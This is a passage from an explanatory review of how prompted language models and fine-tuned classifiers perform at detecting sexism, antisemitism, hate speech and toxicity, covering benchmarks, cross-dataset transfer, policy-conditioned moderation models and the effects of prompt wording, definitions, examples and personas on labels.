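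The most recent result is for Arabic. In a few-shot test, Bazaid and Zubiaga gave GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, their definition of sexism and 24 labelled comments. Its macro-F1 was 0.799, slightly above the 0.771 of AraBERT, a small model that they had trained on several thousand comments. Terra flagged too many comments about gender as sexist, including religious advice on modest dress and neutral debate about the roles of men and women, whereas the trained models missed sexism that was only implied or that prescribed how women should behave. A platform that chose between the models by macro-F1 alone could unintentionally remove religious discussion.

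A majority label also hides differences between groups of people. In the 2024 edition of EXIST, six annotators of different ages and genders labelled each tweet. *Demographic Biases and Gaps in the Perception of Sexism* (Tavarez-Rodríguez, Sánchez-Vega and López-Monroy, 2025) found that language models matched the overall opinion to some extent but did not reproduce the differences between the groups. Asking a model to answer "as a young woman would" is therefore a poor way to learn how young women would label a text.

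### Antisemitism and other stereotypes

Prejudice against a named group raises the same problem of definition, sometimes with political consequences. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets, 17% of which annotators had labelled antisemitic. The annotators used the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition, which many governments have adopted. Critics of the definition worry about free speech, mainly because its examples of antisemitism include the claim that the existence of a State of Israel is a racist endeavour.

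The prompts required a yes or no answer under this definition. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, had an F1 of 0.57 on the antisemitic tweets when the prompt contained the definition and its examples. This rose to 0.66 when the prompt also took the model through steps such as checking for sarcasm and deciding whether the tweet's author was spreading antisemitism or raising awareness of it. In both cases the label was the majority answer from 30 runs. These F1 scores cover only the antisemitic class, so they are not comparable with the macro-F1 scores above.

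Patel and colleagues then read 260 tweets that all eight models had labelled wrongly. The largest group, 28%, involved offensive language, tone or stereotypes, and included most of the false alarms. For example, every model flagged a tweet that accused Israel of using its weapons for genocide, which the annotators had not considered antisemitic. Another 25% were quotations or news reports, which accounted for most of the misses. The models also mistakenly flagged tweets in which a typing error had turned "likes" into a slur, and a tweet about the baseball player Kiké Hernández, whose first name resembles the same slur.

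Some of the misses may have occurred because the models were given only the text, while the annotators could also look at images, links and replies. The scores are a weak guide to what the best current models can do, because the models tested date from 2025 or earlier and none was a leading commercial one.

There is little recent evidence on stereotypes in general. In Fettach and De Bie's test, stereotyping was one of the categories the models located best, but their average F1 for locating the passages was only 0.18 with ten examples in the prompt. This figure is imprecise because only 14 of the 50 articles contained any stereotyping.

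### Grading bias in model outputs

To test whether a chatbot gives biased answers, a developer can ask it a fixed set of questions and have a second language model, called a judge, grade the replies. The judge's prompt contains the reply, a definition of bias and a rating scale. Wessel and colleagues used a similar prompt for news articles, asking for a bias rating from 1 to 6 and a confidence rating from 1 to 7.

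A trained classifier can also do the grading, as in the tool for comparing chatbots that *LLM BiasScope* (2026) describes. To choose the classifier, the developers tested candidates on BABE and on CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 sentence pairs in which one version fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. Neither dataset contains text like a chatbot's answer of several paragraphs, so a classifier that scores well on them may not grade such answers well.

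The prompted models' ratings of Wessel and colleagues' news articles matched people's ratings only moderately, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.51 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed much more closely with each other, at 0.73 to 0.82. A developer who checked one model against the other would conclude that both were reliable, even if they shared the same errors. However, two people given the same definition also often disagreed, especially about gender bias, which probably explains part of the low correlation between models and people.

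The models also gave lower ratings than people did, averaging 2.1 to 2.5 compared with 3.1. An average of 2.2 from a model used as a judge is therefore hard to interpret without human ratings of the same texts. The judge's confidence barely varied, so it does not help identify doubtful cases.

Human checks can make a model look more accurate than it is if people see its answers first. For the *Media Bias Detector* (2025), a tool that uses GPT models to label news coverage, the developers asked people to read the model's answers and assess whether they were reasonable. They chose this method because reasonable people often disagree about bias, but people may accept a label that they would not have chosen themselves. In *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026), GPT agreed very closely with the final labels of a dataset that language models had helped to build. When an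 expert labelled 100 of the comments without seeing the models' answers, agreement was only moderate to substantial.

A judge might also favour text from its own model family, perhaps because models in the same family use similar phrasing or treat the same positions as neutral. Comparing average ratings is not enough to test this, since one family's answers may really be less biased. In a fair test, several models would answer the same questions, and judges from each family and human raters would rate all the answers. If Claude rated Claude's answers 0.5 points less biased than people did, but rated GPT's answers the same as people did, that would be evidence of favouritism. Wessel and colleagues' results cannot be used to test for this, because all their texts were news articles. Using a judge from another company avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but its ratings may not be independent,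 since GPT-4o and Claude agree closely.

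## Do smaller trained models do better?

A small model trained on a dataset's own labels can match or beat a much larger prompted model on that dataset. On other datasets it often does far worse, sometimes barely better than a classifier that never flags anything. Developers have also built small models that users can adapt with a written instruction. The best of these come close to the leading commercial models on some datasets but not on others.

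### How fine-tuning works

Most small text classifiers start from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or from a relative such as RoBERTa or DistilBERT. Developers train the model on large amounts of ordinary text to predict hidden words from the words around them. This gives the model a general representation of language but no category for toxic text, which a user adds by fine-tuning the model on labelled examples.

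Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, followed the usual procedure to train a multilingual version of BERT on offensive tweets. The model turns each text into a list of 768 numbers, h. A new final layer multiplies the list by a table of weights, W, and adds a list of constants, b, to give one score per class:

z = Wh + b

A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. For class i out of K classes,

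p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

The training program then compares the probabilities with the human label. If the label is class c, the loss for that text is

loss = −w_c × log(p_c), with w_c = N / (K × n_c)

where N is the number of training texts and n_c is the number in class c. The loss is large when the model gave the correct class a low probability, and the weight w_c makes errors on a rare class more costly. With 80 toxic comments among 1,000, for example, the weight is 6.25 for a toxic comment and 0.54 for a non-toxic one. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the loss, moves on to the next batch of texts, and stops when the score on a separate validation set no longer improves.

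In this procedure, the model gets no definition of "offensive", only labels, so it learns whatever patterns predict them. These patterns include the annotators' unwritten conventions and accidents of how the researchers collected the texts. If most hateful posts in the training set contain slurs, the model can reduce its loss by treating slurs as a sign of hate. It may then flag a post that quotes a slur to condemn it and miss a hostile post in polite words. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which trained classifiers relied on keywords in this way.

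### Results on the training dataset

In the much-cited paper *Fine-Tuned ‘Small’ LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models*, Bucher and Martini (2024) compared five small models with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on four tasks, none of them about toxicity. A fine-tuned model scored highest on every task. RoBERTa Large had a macro-F1 of 0.90 at judging whether news about the US economy was positive or negative, and GPT-4 had 0.84. The gap was much wider, 0.92 against 0.51, for classifying tweets as supporting or opposing Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court.

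The widest gaps probably exaggerate the advantage of training. The published prompt for the Kavanaugh tweets was about the attitude "towards the given text" and never mentioned Kavanaugh. On another task, detecting anger in German political texts, GPT-4 was right on 20% of the texts and Claude 3 Opus on 15%. Reversing every answer would have raised those scores to 80% and 85%, close to the 88% that most trained models scored, so miscoded labels seem more likely than an inability to recognise anger. The economic news is a fairer comparison, and the gap was six points there.

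Newer results on hate speech also favor smaller trained models but are less one-sided. Paschalides and colleagues trained two classifiers on 5,000 HateXplain posts to separate hateful, offensive and normal posts. One was DistilBERT, and the other used a much older method, TF-IDF with logistic regression, which counts words and short character strings, gives rarer ones more weight, and learns how strongly each one indicates each label. The older method had a macro-F1 of 0.639, DistilBERT had 0.629, and GPT-6 Sol, with a definition but no training, had 0.604.

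With 1,000 test posts, gaps of two or three points could partly be due to chance. Still, a method based on counting words did about as well as one of the leading commercial models. HateXplain's labels must depend heavily on vocabulary, and a classifier can learn which words matter to these annotators without learning what the posts mean. DistilBERT and Sol had the same F1 on offensive posts (0.448), so DistilBERT's small lead came from the hateful and normal ones.

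When the only labels were "hate" and "non-hate", DistilBERT scored between 0.80 and 0.82 on each of the three datasets that supplied its training texts. It beat Sol by at least 11 points on MHS and slightly on HateXplain, but Sol led by 0.897 to 0.803 on Dynamic. People wrote Dynamic's texts to fool trained classifiers, which may explain why more than 28,000 training examples were not enough for DistilBERT to catch up.

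### How many labelled examples are needed?

Bucher and Martini fine-tuned RoBERTa Large on 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 labelled texts from each of their four tasks. Its scores rose quickly at first and began to level off between 200 and 500 texts. With more than 200 texts, it beat a competing model that had not been trained on the tasks in all four cases.

That competitor was BART, a Facebook model much smaller than GPT-4. It classifies a text by estimating whether the text implies a statement such as "This text is hate speech." When Paschalides and colleagues tested the same version of BART on hate speech, it scored between 0.20 and 0.41, far below any commercial model. Two hundred labels is therefore a poor estimate of how many are needed to overtake a model like GPT-6 Sol.

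The results for current models suggest that no single number of labelled examples is enough for a smaller trained model to do better. A model trained on five thousand posts slightly outperformed Sol on HateXplain's three labels, but AraBERT trained on Bazaid and Zubiaga's several thousand Arabic comments still did worse than a few-shot GPT-5.6 Terra. Much probably depends on how far the annotators' conventions differ from what a prompted model would infer. A few hundred labels might be enough for a trained model to do better if the difference is large, but more labels will help it little if the difference is small.

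A small set of labels can also be useful without training. Paschalides and colleagues used 200 labelled texts to choose a threshold for Laya, a free structured decision model. On HateXplain, this raised its macro-F1 from 0.733 to 0.795, above Sol and close to a DistilBERT trained on 15,000 posts. On MHS and Dynamic, it made almost no difference. Repeating the experiment takes only 200 labels, so it makes sense to try it before paying for thousands.

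### What happens on a different dataset

The main argument against small trained models is that they perform poorly on datasets they weren't trained on. The table shows DistilBERT's macro-F1 on the dataset it was trained on and on two others, with Sol for comparison.

| Model | Its own dataset | Dynamic | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT trained on Dynamic | 0.803 | as left | 0.845 |
| DistilBERT trained on MHS | 0.80–0.82 | 0.429 | 0.273 |
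| DistilBERT trained on HateXplain | 0.80–0.82 | 0.461 | 0.334 |
| GPT-6 Sol, not trained for the task | none | 0.897 | 0.976 |

A classifier that labelled every HateCheck sentence "non-hate" would score 0.24, so the model trained on MHS had learned almost nothing that helped on HateCheck. HateCheck is especially hard for models that rely on keywords, because it includes harmless sentences with hateful words and hateful sentences without them.

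A badly placed threshold could explain only part of such a drop. Girón and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random hateful text a higher score than a random harmless one. AUC does not depend on the threshold, and guessing gives 0.5. A BERT model trained on MHS scored 0.869 on MHS and 0.663 on HateCheck. Another, trained on HateXplain, fell from 0.866 to 0.600. These models often ranked harmless sentences above hateful ones, which changing the threshold cannot correct.

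Paschalides and colleagues warn against attributing the drops only to the datasets' different definitions of hate speech, because the datasets also differ in where the texts came from, who labelled them and how many are hateful. The one successful transfer supports their caution. Dynamic and HateCheck define hate speech differently, but DistilBERT went from one to the other without losing accuracy. Both consist of texts that people wrote to test classifiers, so similar texts may matter more than a shared definition. To isolate the effect of definitions, researchers would need people to label the same texts under several definitions.

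Ren and colleagues tried to separate the effect of changing the dataset from the effect of changing the language. They trained their model on OLID, a set of English tweets, and tested it on MLMA, a dataset in English, French and Arabic. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.795 on OLID to 0.431 on MLMA's English posts. Both sets of posts were in English, so the researchers attributed the whole loss of 0.364 to the change of dataset. Macro-F1 was a further 0.065 lower on the French posts and 0.177 lower on the Arabic ones, which they attributed to language.

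The researchers attribute the loss on the English posts mainly to different annotation standards, but it also reflects different texts and a different class balance. About a third of the OLID tweets are offensive, compared with 88% of MLMA's English posts. The MLMA share is so high partly because the researchers counted every post as offensive unless its only label was "normal". Labelling every MLMA English post offensive would score 0.47, which is higher than the trained model's score.

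Retraining on a few examples from the new dataset helped little. With 500 labelled English MLMA posts, the model's score on that dataset rose to 0.510, barely above the 0.47 for flagging everything. Its score on the original OLID tweets fell to an average of 0.435 across three runs (0.371, 0.686 and 0.248). When Ren and colleagues instead trained on thousands of new posts together with some or all of the old tweets, the model still scored at least 0.754 on OLID and reached between 0.512 and 0.538 on the English MLMA posts. A platform that updates a classifier after a policy change should therefore keep its old training data and retest the model on old and new posts.

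### Larger models and broader training

Poor transfer is mainly a weakness of the smallest models. Girón and colleagues also fine-tuned open chat-style models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), compared with about 0.1 billion for BERT. After fine-tuning on MHS, Gemma 3 4B had an AUC of 0.941 on HateCheck, compared with 0.812 when the researchers simply asked the original model whether each text was hate speech. The fine-tuned model also did better than the original on the three other datasets it had not seen in training. Fine-tuning a small open model on someone else's labels can therefore be better than not fine-tuning it. This does not always hold, since a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on HateXplain fell to 0.524 on HateCheck, hardly better than guessing.

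Another approach is to train one model on many datasets at once, so that no single set of conventions dominates. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, combined 36 English datasets with about 650,000 examples. They rewrote each example as a question and an answer, such as "Should the text be classified as hateful?" followed by "yes" or "no". They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to produce HIPPO. They tested HIPPO on 17 tasks, mostly classification, from nine of the datasets, using texts that were not in its training data.

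HIPPO's average score was 0.703, compared with 0.680 for models trained separately on each dataset and 0.553 for GPT-5-mini. The comparison with GPT-5-mini is uneven, because HIPPO was trained on thousands of examples of each dataset's conventions, while GPT-5-mini got a short prompt with no definitions.

Edman and colleagues also retrained the model nine times, each time leaving out one of the test datasets and then testing the model on it. The average score was 0.564, compared with 0.504 for Qwen3-4B without any of this training. Training on other hate-speech datasets therefore added six points, and examples from the target dataset added another fourteen. A platform with its own policy and no labels can realistically expect a gain from such a model closer to six points than to twenty.

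The gain was also uneven, with scores falling on six of the 17 tasks when the model had not been trained on the dataset. Three of these tasks involved deciding whether an insult was aimed at a particular target. This is true of about half the examples in one dataset and more than 85% in the two others, so training on one could make the model less accurate on another. Training only on English also lowered HIPPO's classification scores in other languages.

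### Models trained to apply a written policy

The best-documented policy-conditioned model is CoPE, which has 9 billion parameters and is built on Google's Gemma 2. It takes a policy and a text and returns a single token, 1 if the text falls under the policy and 0 if not.

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained CoPE on data in which the same text has different labels under different policies. For each subject, such as hate speech or harassment, they wrote one moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions. For some subjects they also made small changes to each version, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups. A model that learned only a general idea of hate speech would get many of these examples wrong, so CoPE can do well only by using the policy's wording.

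The method requires policies that leave little room for interpretation. To find ambiguities, the team had a language model rephrase each policy without changing its meaning. A labelling tool based on GPT-4 then labelled the same texts under both wordings, and people reviewed the texts that received different labels. The team revised the policy until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. Some policies may never reach that level, particularly on subjective matters.

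The developers' own tests favour CoPE over GPT-4o, a leading model from 2024. The table shows F1 for the violating class.

| Test set | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, developers' own | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Hate speech, ETHOS (public dataset) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Toxicity, developers' own | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Self-harm, developers' own | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Harassment, developers' own | 0.73 | 0.30 |

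The developers did not train CoPE on the test texts or policies, but their own test sets came from the same labelling process as the training data, which gives CoPE an advantage. On ETHOS, which other researchers labelled, the two models tied. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, two moderation models with fixed categories, were one or two points behind them, so taking a policy as input made little difference on a conventional hate-speech test.

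CoPE also had mixed results in the independent tests by Paschalides and colleagues. Its macro-F1 was 0.936 on HateCheck and 0.826 on Dynamic, but 0.676 on MHS and 0.641 on HateXplain, where it scored more than 13 points below Sol. The researchers ran a compressed version of CoPE to fit their hardware, which may have reduced its accuracy.

More surprisingly, CoPE scored about two points lower on each dataset with the dataset's definition than without it. This does not prove that CoPE ignores policies, since the annotators may not have followed the definition closely. Human labels made under a precise policy would be a better test, and the closest available result to such a test is the tie on ETHOS.

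OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, also takes a policy as part of the prompt. Unlike CoPE, it writes out several steps of reasoning before it gives a label. A reviewer can read this reasoning, but generating it takes extra time.

Dedicated moderation endpoints are online services that check a text against the vendor's own categories. According to Chakrabarti and colleagues, OpenAI's omni-moderation is based on GPT-4o, accepts text and images, and returns a yes/no answer and a confidence score for each category. Mistral's service, built on a model with 8 billion parameters, returns a yes/no answer and a severity score. As with Perspective API, users cannot rewrite the definitions. Chakrabarti and colleagues did not test these two services or gpt-oss-safeguard, and their performance cannot be inferred from CoPE's scores.

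### Structured decision models

Structured decision models differ in how they compute scores. TypeSafe has not disclosed how Jev works. Laya is built on ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT. It takes the question, the permitted answers and the text as a single input, with a marker before each answer, and an added layer turns the model's output at each marker into a score. Decider is a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned to choose among lettered options. Its score for each option comes from the probability of that option's letter. SemIf also uses letter probabilities, but takes them from an ordinary language model with no extra training.

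The table shows the macro-F1 that Paschalides and colleagues measured when they gave each model the dataset's definition.

| Model | Dynamic | MHS | HateXplain | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.826 | 0.691 | 0.738 | 0.960 |
| Laya | 0.655 | 0.695 | 0.733 | 0.701 |
| Decider | 0.586 | 0.801 | 0.677 | 0.730 |
| SemIf with Qwen3.5-4B | 0.674 | 0.719 | 0.688 | 0.782 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.897 | 0.682 | 0.776 | 0.976 |

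Jev is the strongest of the four on every dataset except MHS, and on Dynamic it beats the DistilBERT trained on that dataset. Decider is the best of the four on MHS and the worst on Dynamic. On MHS it does about as well as a DistilBERT trained on 26,000 of the dataset's comments, possibly because Decider's own training data included MHS or something labelled like it.

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) compared Jev and Laya with Detoxify, a family of small models trained to detect toxicity. On about 14,000 OLID tweets, the best version of Detoxify was right on 81% and Jev on 74%, but their F1 scores on the offensive tweets were almost the same (0.657 for Detoxify and 0.661 for Jev). Jev therefore caught more of the offensive tweets but also raised more false alarms.

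The models also had to separate HateXplain's offensive posts from its normal ones. Jev's F1 was 0.655, and no version of Detoxify scored above 0.570. Labelling every post offensive would score about 0.58, so neither did well. Laya's F1 was 0.113, because it missed nearly all the offensive posts.

Moderators often need to know which rule a post breaks, and this is much harder for the models than detecting a violation. Mazzoni and Failla gave Jev 41 rules from Facebook's hate-speech policy and 3,302 sentences, most of which broke one of them. Jev flagged 98% of the violations, but it gave the correct answer, either the right rule or "no rules broken", for only 29% of the sentences. Accuracy rose to 52% when the researchers added the five most similar sentences from a labelled collection, with the decision for each. The same method raised Jev's F1 on unsafe posts from the social network Bluesky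 from 0.73 to 0.79.

Past decisions can thus supply some of the conventions that a small model would learn through fine-tuning, and a platform can replace those decisions without retraining a model. But the benefit depends on the model. On OLID, showing Laya similar past examples reduced its accuracy from 73% to 60%.

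## How much does the wording of the prompt change the labels?

Changing the prompt can alter many labels without making them more accurate. In one test of GPT-3.5, adding a single space to the prompt changed about one answer in twenty. In a test of structured decision models, adding a definition of hate speech changed up to 28% of the labels. Many labels change because the new wording makes the model more likely or less likely to flag borderline texts, which corrects some errors and introduces others.

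### Flips that accuracy hides

The flip rate is the share of texts whose label changes when the prompt, the run or the model changes. An analyst could label 1,000 comments as toxic or not toxic with prompt A, then again with prompt B, and compare both sets with the human labels.

| | Right with B | Wrong with B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with A | 740 | 60 |
| Wrong with A | 60 | 140 |

Both prompts label 800 of the 1,000 comments correctly, an accuracy of 80%, but they disagree on 120 comments, so the flip rate is 12%. With only two possible labels, every flip either corrects an error or introduces one. Here there are 60 of each, so accuracy does not change. Two prompts with 80% accuracy could disagree on as many as 40% of the comments if they had no errors in common.

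The direction of the flips affects the count of toxic comments. If all 120 go from "not toxic" to "toxic", the count rises by 120 while accuracy stays the same. The new prompt has then lowered the model's threshold for labelling a comment toxic, even if the analyst sees only written answers, not scores. If equal numbers flip each way, the count doesn't change, but a platform using the labels would remove different people's comments.

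### Wording and answer format

*The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (Salinas and Morstatter, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on eleven classification tasks, including one on toxic comments, and compared 11,000 answers for each version of the prompt. Adding a space at the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 answers, but accuracy only fell from 78.6% to 78.5% or 78.4%. The extra character slightly changes the probability of each possible answer, which is enough to change the model's choice when two answers are almost equally likely. Some answers might have changed anyway, since GPT-3.5 does not always give the same answer to the same prompt.

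The answer format made more difference. Asking for a particular format, such as JSON, changed at least 10% of the answers. Accuracy was 79.6% with no required format, 78.5% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 73.2% when the researchers also turned on an OpenAI setting that forces valid JSON. That setting may work better today, but a change meant only to help a script read the replies can still affect the labels.

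Morbidoni and Sarra tested how much GPT-3.5's labels for misogyny changed when they repeated a prompt and when they reworded it. Five runs of the same short prompt produced sets of labels that agreed at a kappa of 0.96 to 0.98. Agreement between seven wordings of the question ranged from 0.74 to 0.94, and was lowest between a question that used the word "misogynistic" and one about contempt or prejudice towards women.

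GPT-3.5 seems to have applied a stricter threshold when the question mentioned contempt or prejudice than when it said "misogynistic". Precision was higher (0.43 instead of 0.34) and recall was lower (0.65 instead of 0.77). These figures imply that the model flagged about 195 of the 1,303 posts when asked about contempt or prejudice, and about 290 when asked about misogyny. A kappa of 0.74 means that the two sets of labels differed on roughly 105 posts, so almost all of these must be posts that the model flagged only when the question said "misogynistic".

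Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, tested 16 prompts on 3,480 social media comments. Asking for a numerical score instead of a label lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 74.0% to 68.6%, and cutting the prompt to about half its length lowered it from 73.4% to 69.2%. The accuracy of Google's PaLM 2 fell by six or seven percentage points in each case. Only 17% of the comments were toxic, so labelling every comment as non-toxic would have been 83% accurate, which is higher than GPT-3.5's accuracy.

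Some rewordings change the results much more than others. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a study of business texts, using synonyms shifted the results by about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Rearranging the clauses of the prompt shifted them by 8 to 28 points.

### Supplied definitions

A definition in the prompt can give the model a rule it could not have inferred, such as EXIST's rule that a complaint about sexism counts as sexist. It can also make the model stricter or more lenient in general, which may or may not bring its labels closer to the annotators'.

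In HateDecide, Paschalides and colleagues tested six configurations of decision models, as well as CoPE, on four datasets, with and without each dataset's definition in the prompt. Adding the definition changed between 2.8% and 28% of the decision models' labels. Macro-F1 rose significantly in 8 of the 28 comparisons and fell significantly in 8. The other 12 were inconclusive. The test did not include GPT-6 Sol or GPT-5.6 Luna, so it doesn't show how definitions affect them.

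The table gives four of the comparisons. The percentages are shares of all texts.

| Model and dataset | Labels changed | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev on HateCheck | 2.8% | 1.4% | 1.4% | +0.1 |
| SemIf with Qwen3.5-2B on Dynamic | 19.1% | 7.9% | 11.2% | +0.7 |
| SemIf with Qwen3.5-4B on Dynamic | 20.9% | 7.1% | 13.8% | −7.2 |
| SemIf with Qwen3.5-2B on HateXplain | 27.9% | 22.4% | 5.5% | +19.7 |

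The large gain in the last row started from a very low score, and even with the definition the model's macro-F1 was only 0.416.

Paschalides and colleagues also tried a generic definition of their own, which none of the annotators had used. On Dynamic and HateXplain, it moved most models' scores in the same direction as the dataset's definition and by a similar amount. For example, SemIf with Qwen3.5-4B lost 8.3 points on Dynamic with the generic definition and 7.2 with the dataset's own. On HateXplain, it gained 11.0 points with the generic definition and 10.3 with the dataset's own. If the models had mainly learned each dataset's particular rules, the generic definition should have had a different effect. The definitions more likely changed how strict the models were overall, although the generic definition also overlaps in content with the datasets' own.

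*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) measured how labels changed when the prompt included either the correct definition of toxicity or a deliberately wrong one. It tested nine models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, on five toxicity datasets. The correct definition changed 11% of the labels and raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. Definitions borrowed from elsewhere changed between 9% and 23% of the labels. The models flagged too few texts, by 7 to 12 percentage points, when given narrow definitions that cover only attacks on identity groups, and too many, by 9 to 13 points, when given broad definitions that cover anything rude or disruptive.

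One of the borrowed definitions gave 82.6% accuracy, slightly higher than the correct one. The annotators may not have followed their own definition closely, or the borrowed one may have happened to set a better threshold. The models' stated confidence averaged between 85% and 91% under every definition, so a user could not rely on it to detect a mismatch.

Extra detail seems to help when it addresses a case that the model gets wrong. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested increasingly detailed definitions on three datasets, with mixed results overall. But on HateCheck, adding an element about a particular type of hate improved the labels for sentences of that type.

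### Splitting the question into criteria

An analyst can also break a definition into several questions. For MHS, Paschalides and colleagues asked models whether a comment targeted someone because of an innate characteristic, and whether it expressed hostility or malice. They then applied a fixed rule that labelled the comment as hate if both answers were "yes". For comparison, they also asked the models directly for the final label, using a prompt that contained the same definition, rule and questions.

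Splitting the question helped neither GPT model. Luna's macro-F1 fell 6.4 points on MHS, from 0.691 to 0.627, and both models lost more than 5 points on HateXplain. Across all ten models on MHS, HateXplain and Dynamic, splitting significantly raised macro-F1 in 6 of 30 comparisons and lowered it in 11.

Splitting the question in two and requiring a "yes" to both can make a model label fewer texts as hate. This helped SemIf with Qwen3.5-2B, which had labelled almost every MHS comment as hate. The split removed 1,255 false alarms, nearly all of them comments that the model labelled as abusive but not as an attack on an identity. Decider, however, then missed most of the hateful texts in HateCheck, where its recall fell from 0.76 to 0.17. Luna and Sol instead caught more of the hateful texts but raised more false alarms. Separate questions may make it easier to miss the difference between attacking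 a group and insulting one person while mentioning a group.

If splitting mostly moves the threshold, adjusting the threshold directly should work about as well. Paschalides and colleagues tested this for Jev, Laya and SemIf with Qwen3.5-4B, using 200 labelled texts to choose each threshold. Splitting was significantly better than the adjusted threshold in one of nine comparisons and significantly worse in three. Splitting is still useful in appeals, because a reviewer can see which criterion decided the label. However, the separate answers need their own checks, because they can be wrong even when the final label is correct.

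### Labelled examples

Like definitions, labelled examples can supply a rule missing from the prompt. *Offensiveness, Hate, Emotion and GPT* (Bauer, Preisig and Volk, 2024) used a dataset of tweets in which only women and immigrants count as targets of hate speech, but did not mention this in the prompt. When 12 randomly chosen examples were added, GPT-3.5's macro-F1 rose from 0.426 to 0.699. Its precision rose from 45% to over 60%, probably because the examples showed which groups counted.

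The same examples lowered GPT-4's score from 0.649 to 0.628. Bauer and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had seen the dataset in training, in which case it had less to learn from the examples. On a dataset of offensive tweets, 12 random examples lowered both models' scores, GPT-3.5's from 0.726 to 0.674 and GPT-4's from 0.770 to 0.699. A few random examples may be unusual or wrongly labelled, and a model that follows them closely will copy their oddities and errors.

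Choosing the examples automatically does not reliably improve accuracy. In tests by Casanova and colleagues, adding four random examples raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 81.5%. When a program chose the examples to maximise accuracy on 100 labelled texts, the average was 80.2%, and two of the three Llama models did worse than with no examples.

Examples that resemble the text being classified can help much more. *Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection* (Bateni, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, tested three small open models on HateCheck. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, had a macro-F1 of 0.802 without examples, 0.840 with random ones and 0.943 with the most similar ones. The other two models gained 8 and 13 points from similar examples. HateCheck exaggerates this benefit because many of its sentences differ only in the group they name, so an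 example with the same wording and a different group almost reveals the correct label. On real posts from Bluesky, Mazzoni and Failla's method of adding similar past cases raised Jev's F1 by only six points.

### Personas

Some prompts assign the model a persona, a character to answer as. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this changes the labels from four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The prompt described one of the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types, which sort people by four traits, such as whether they rely more on thinking or on feeling. It then told the model that it had this personality and asked whether a text was hate speech.

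Using prompts that assigned it different Myers-Briggs personality types, Qwen2.5-7B labelled 20,620 tweets that human annotators had called either hateful or offensive. Its labels as an ENFP and as an ESFP differed on 63% of the tweets, although these types differ in only one trait. The lowest figure the researchers mention for any pair of types was 8%. As an ESFP, the model scored "yes" above "no" for every tweet, so it flagged them all regardless of content. As an ENFP, it leaned slightly towards "no".

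The flip rate on ordinary posts may be lower, because a leading model would probably be less erratic and the dataset had no harmless tweets. The personas also didn't reproduce the differences between the people they described. In a survey of 293 people, feeling types tended to label more texts as hate speech than thinking types did, but the models were more confident that a text was hate speech when the persona was a thinking type.

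### Reasoning before the answer

Developers can have a model write out its reasoning before it gives a label, which could help most with implied hostility. Kath and colleagues give the example of a post that calls someone "one of those people". The model first works out that the phrase refers to a minority and implies that its members are undesirable, then labels the post as hate speech. They report that such reasoning significantly improves results on subtle texts. Patel and colleagues' step-by-step prompt for antisemitic tweets also improved the labels, but its steps contained specific advice, so the reasoning may not explain all of the improvement.

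Asking for an explanation can also change how readily a model labels text as toxic. When Atreja and colleagues asked Falcon-7B, a small open model, to explain its answers, the share of comments it labelled toxic rose from 78% to 92%. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same comments stayed at 71%. The models could give their explanation after the label, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about the effect of reasoning before labelling.

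The effect on current models is harder to judge. Paschalides and colleagues ran Sol and Luna with reasoning turned off. Turning it on does not always produce reasoning. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) reports that GPT-5 gave none when asked whether "Stop confusing liberals with facts" was toxic, although the setting was on. According to *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), reasoning also removes the user's control over randomness in the GPT-5 models, so differences between labels with and without reasoning may partly reflect a change in randomness.

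Even when a model gives reasons, they may be poor. Green, Shea and colleagues (2026) found in *A comparison of human and ChatGPT classification performance* that GPT-4's reasons for its labels of YouTube and X comments were logically inconsistent.

### Would a better prompt or a vote solve the problem?

Casanova and colleagues collected the texts that each model had labelled wrongly when the prompt only named the category, then added definitions, examples or both to the prompt. This corrected 34.8% of the errors, so most of them remained. The extra information corrected about half of the errors where the model's stated confidence had been between 60% and 70%, but only 21% where it had been above 90%.

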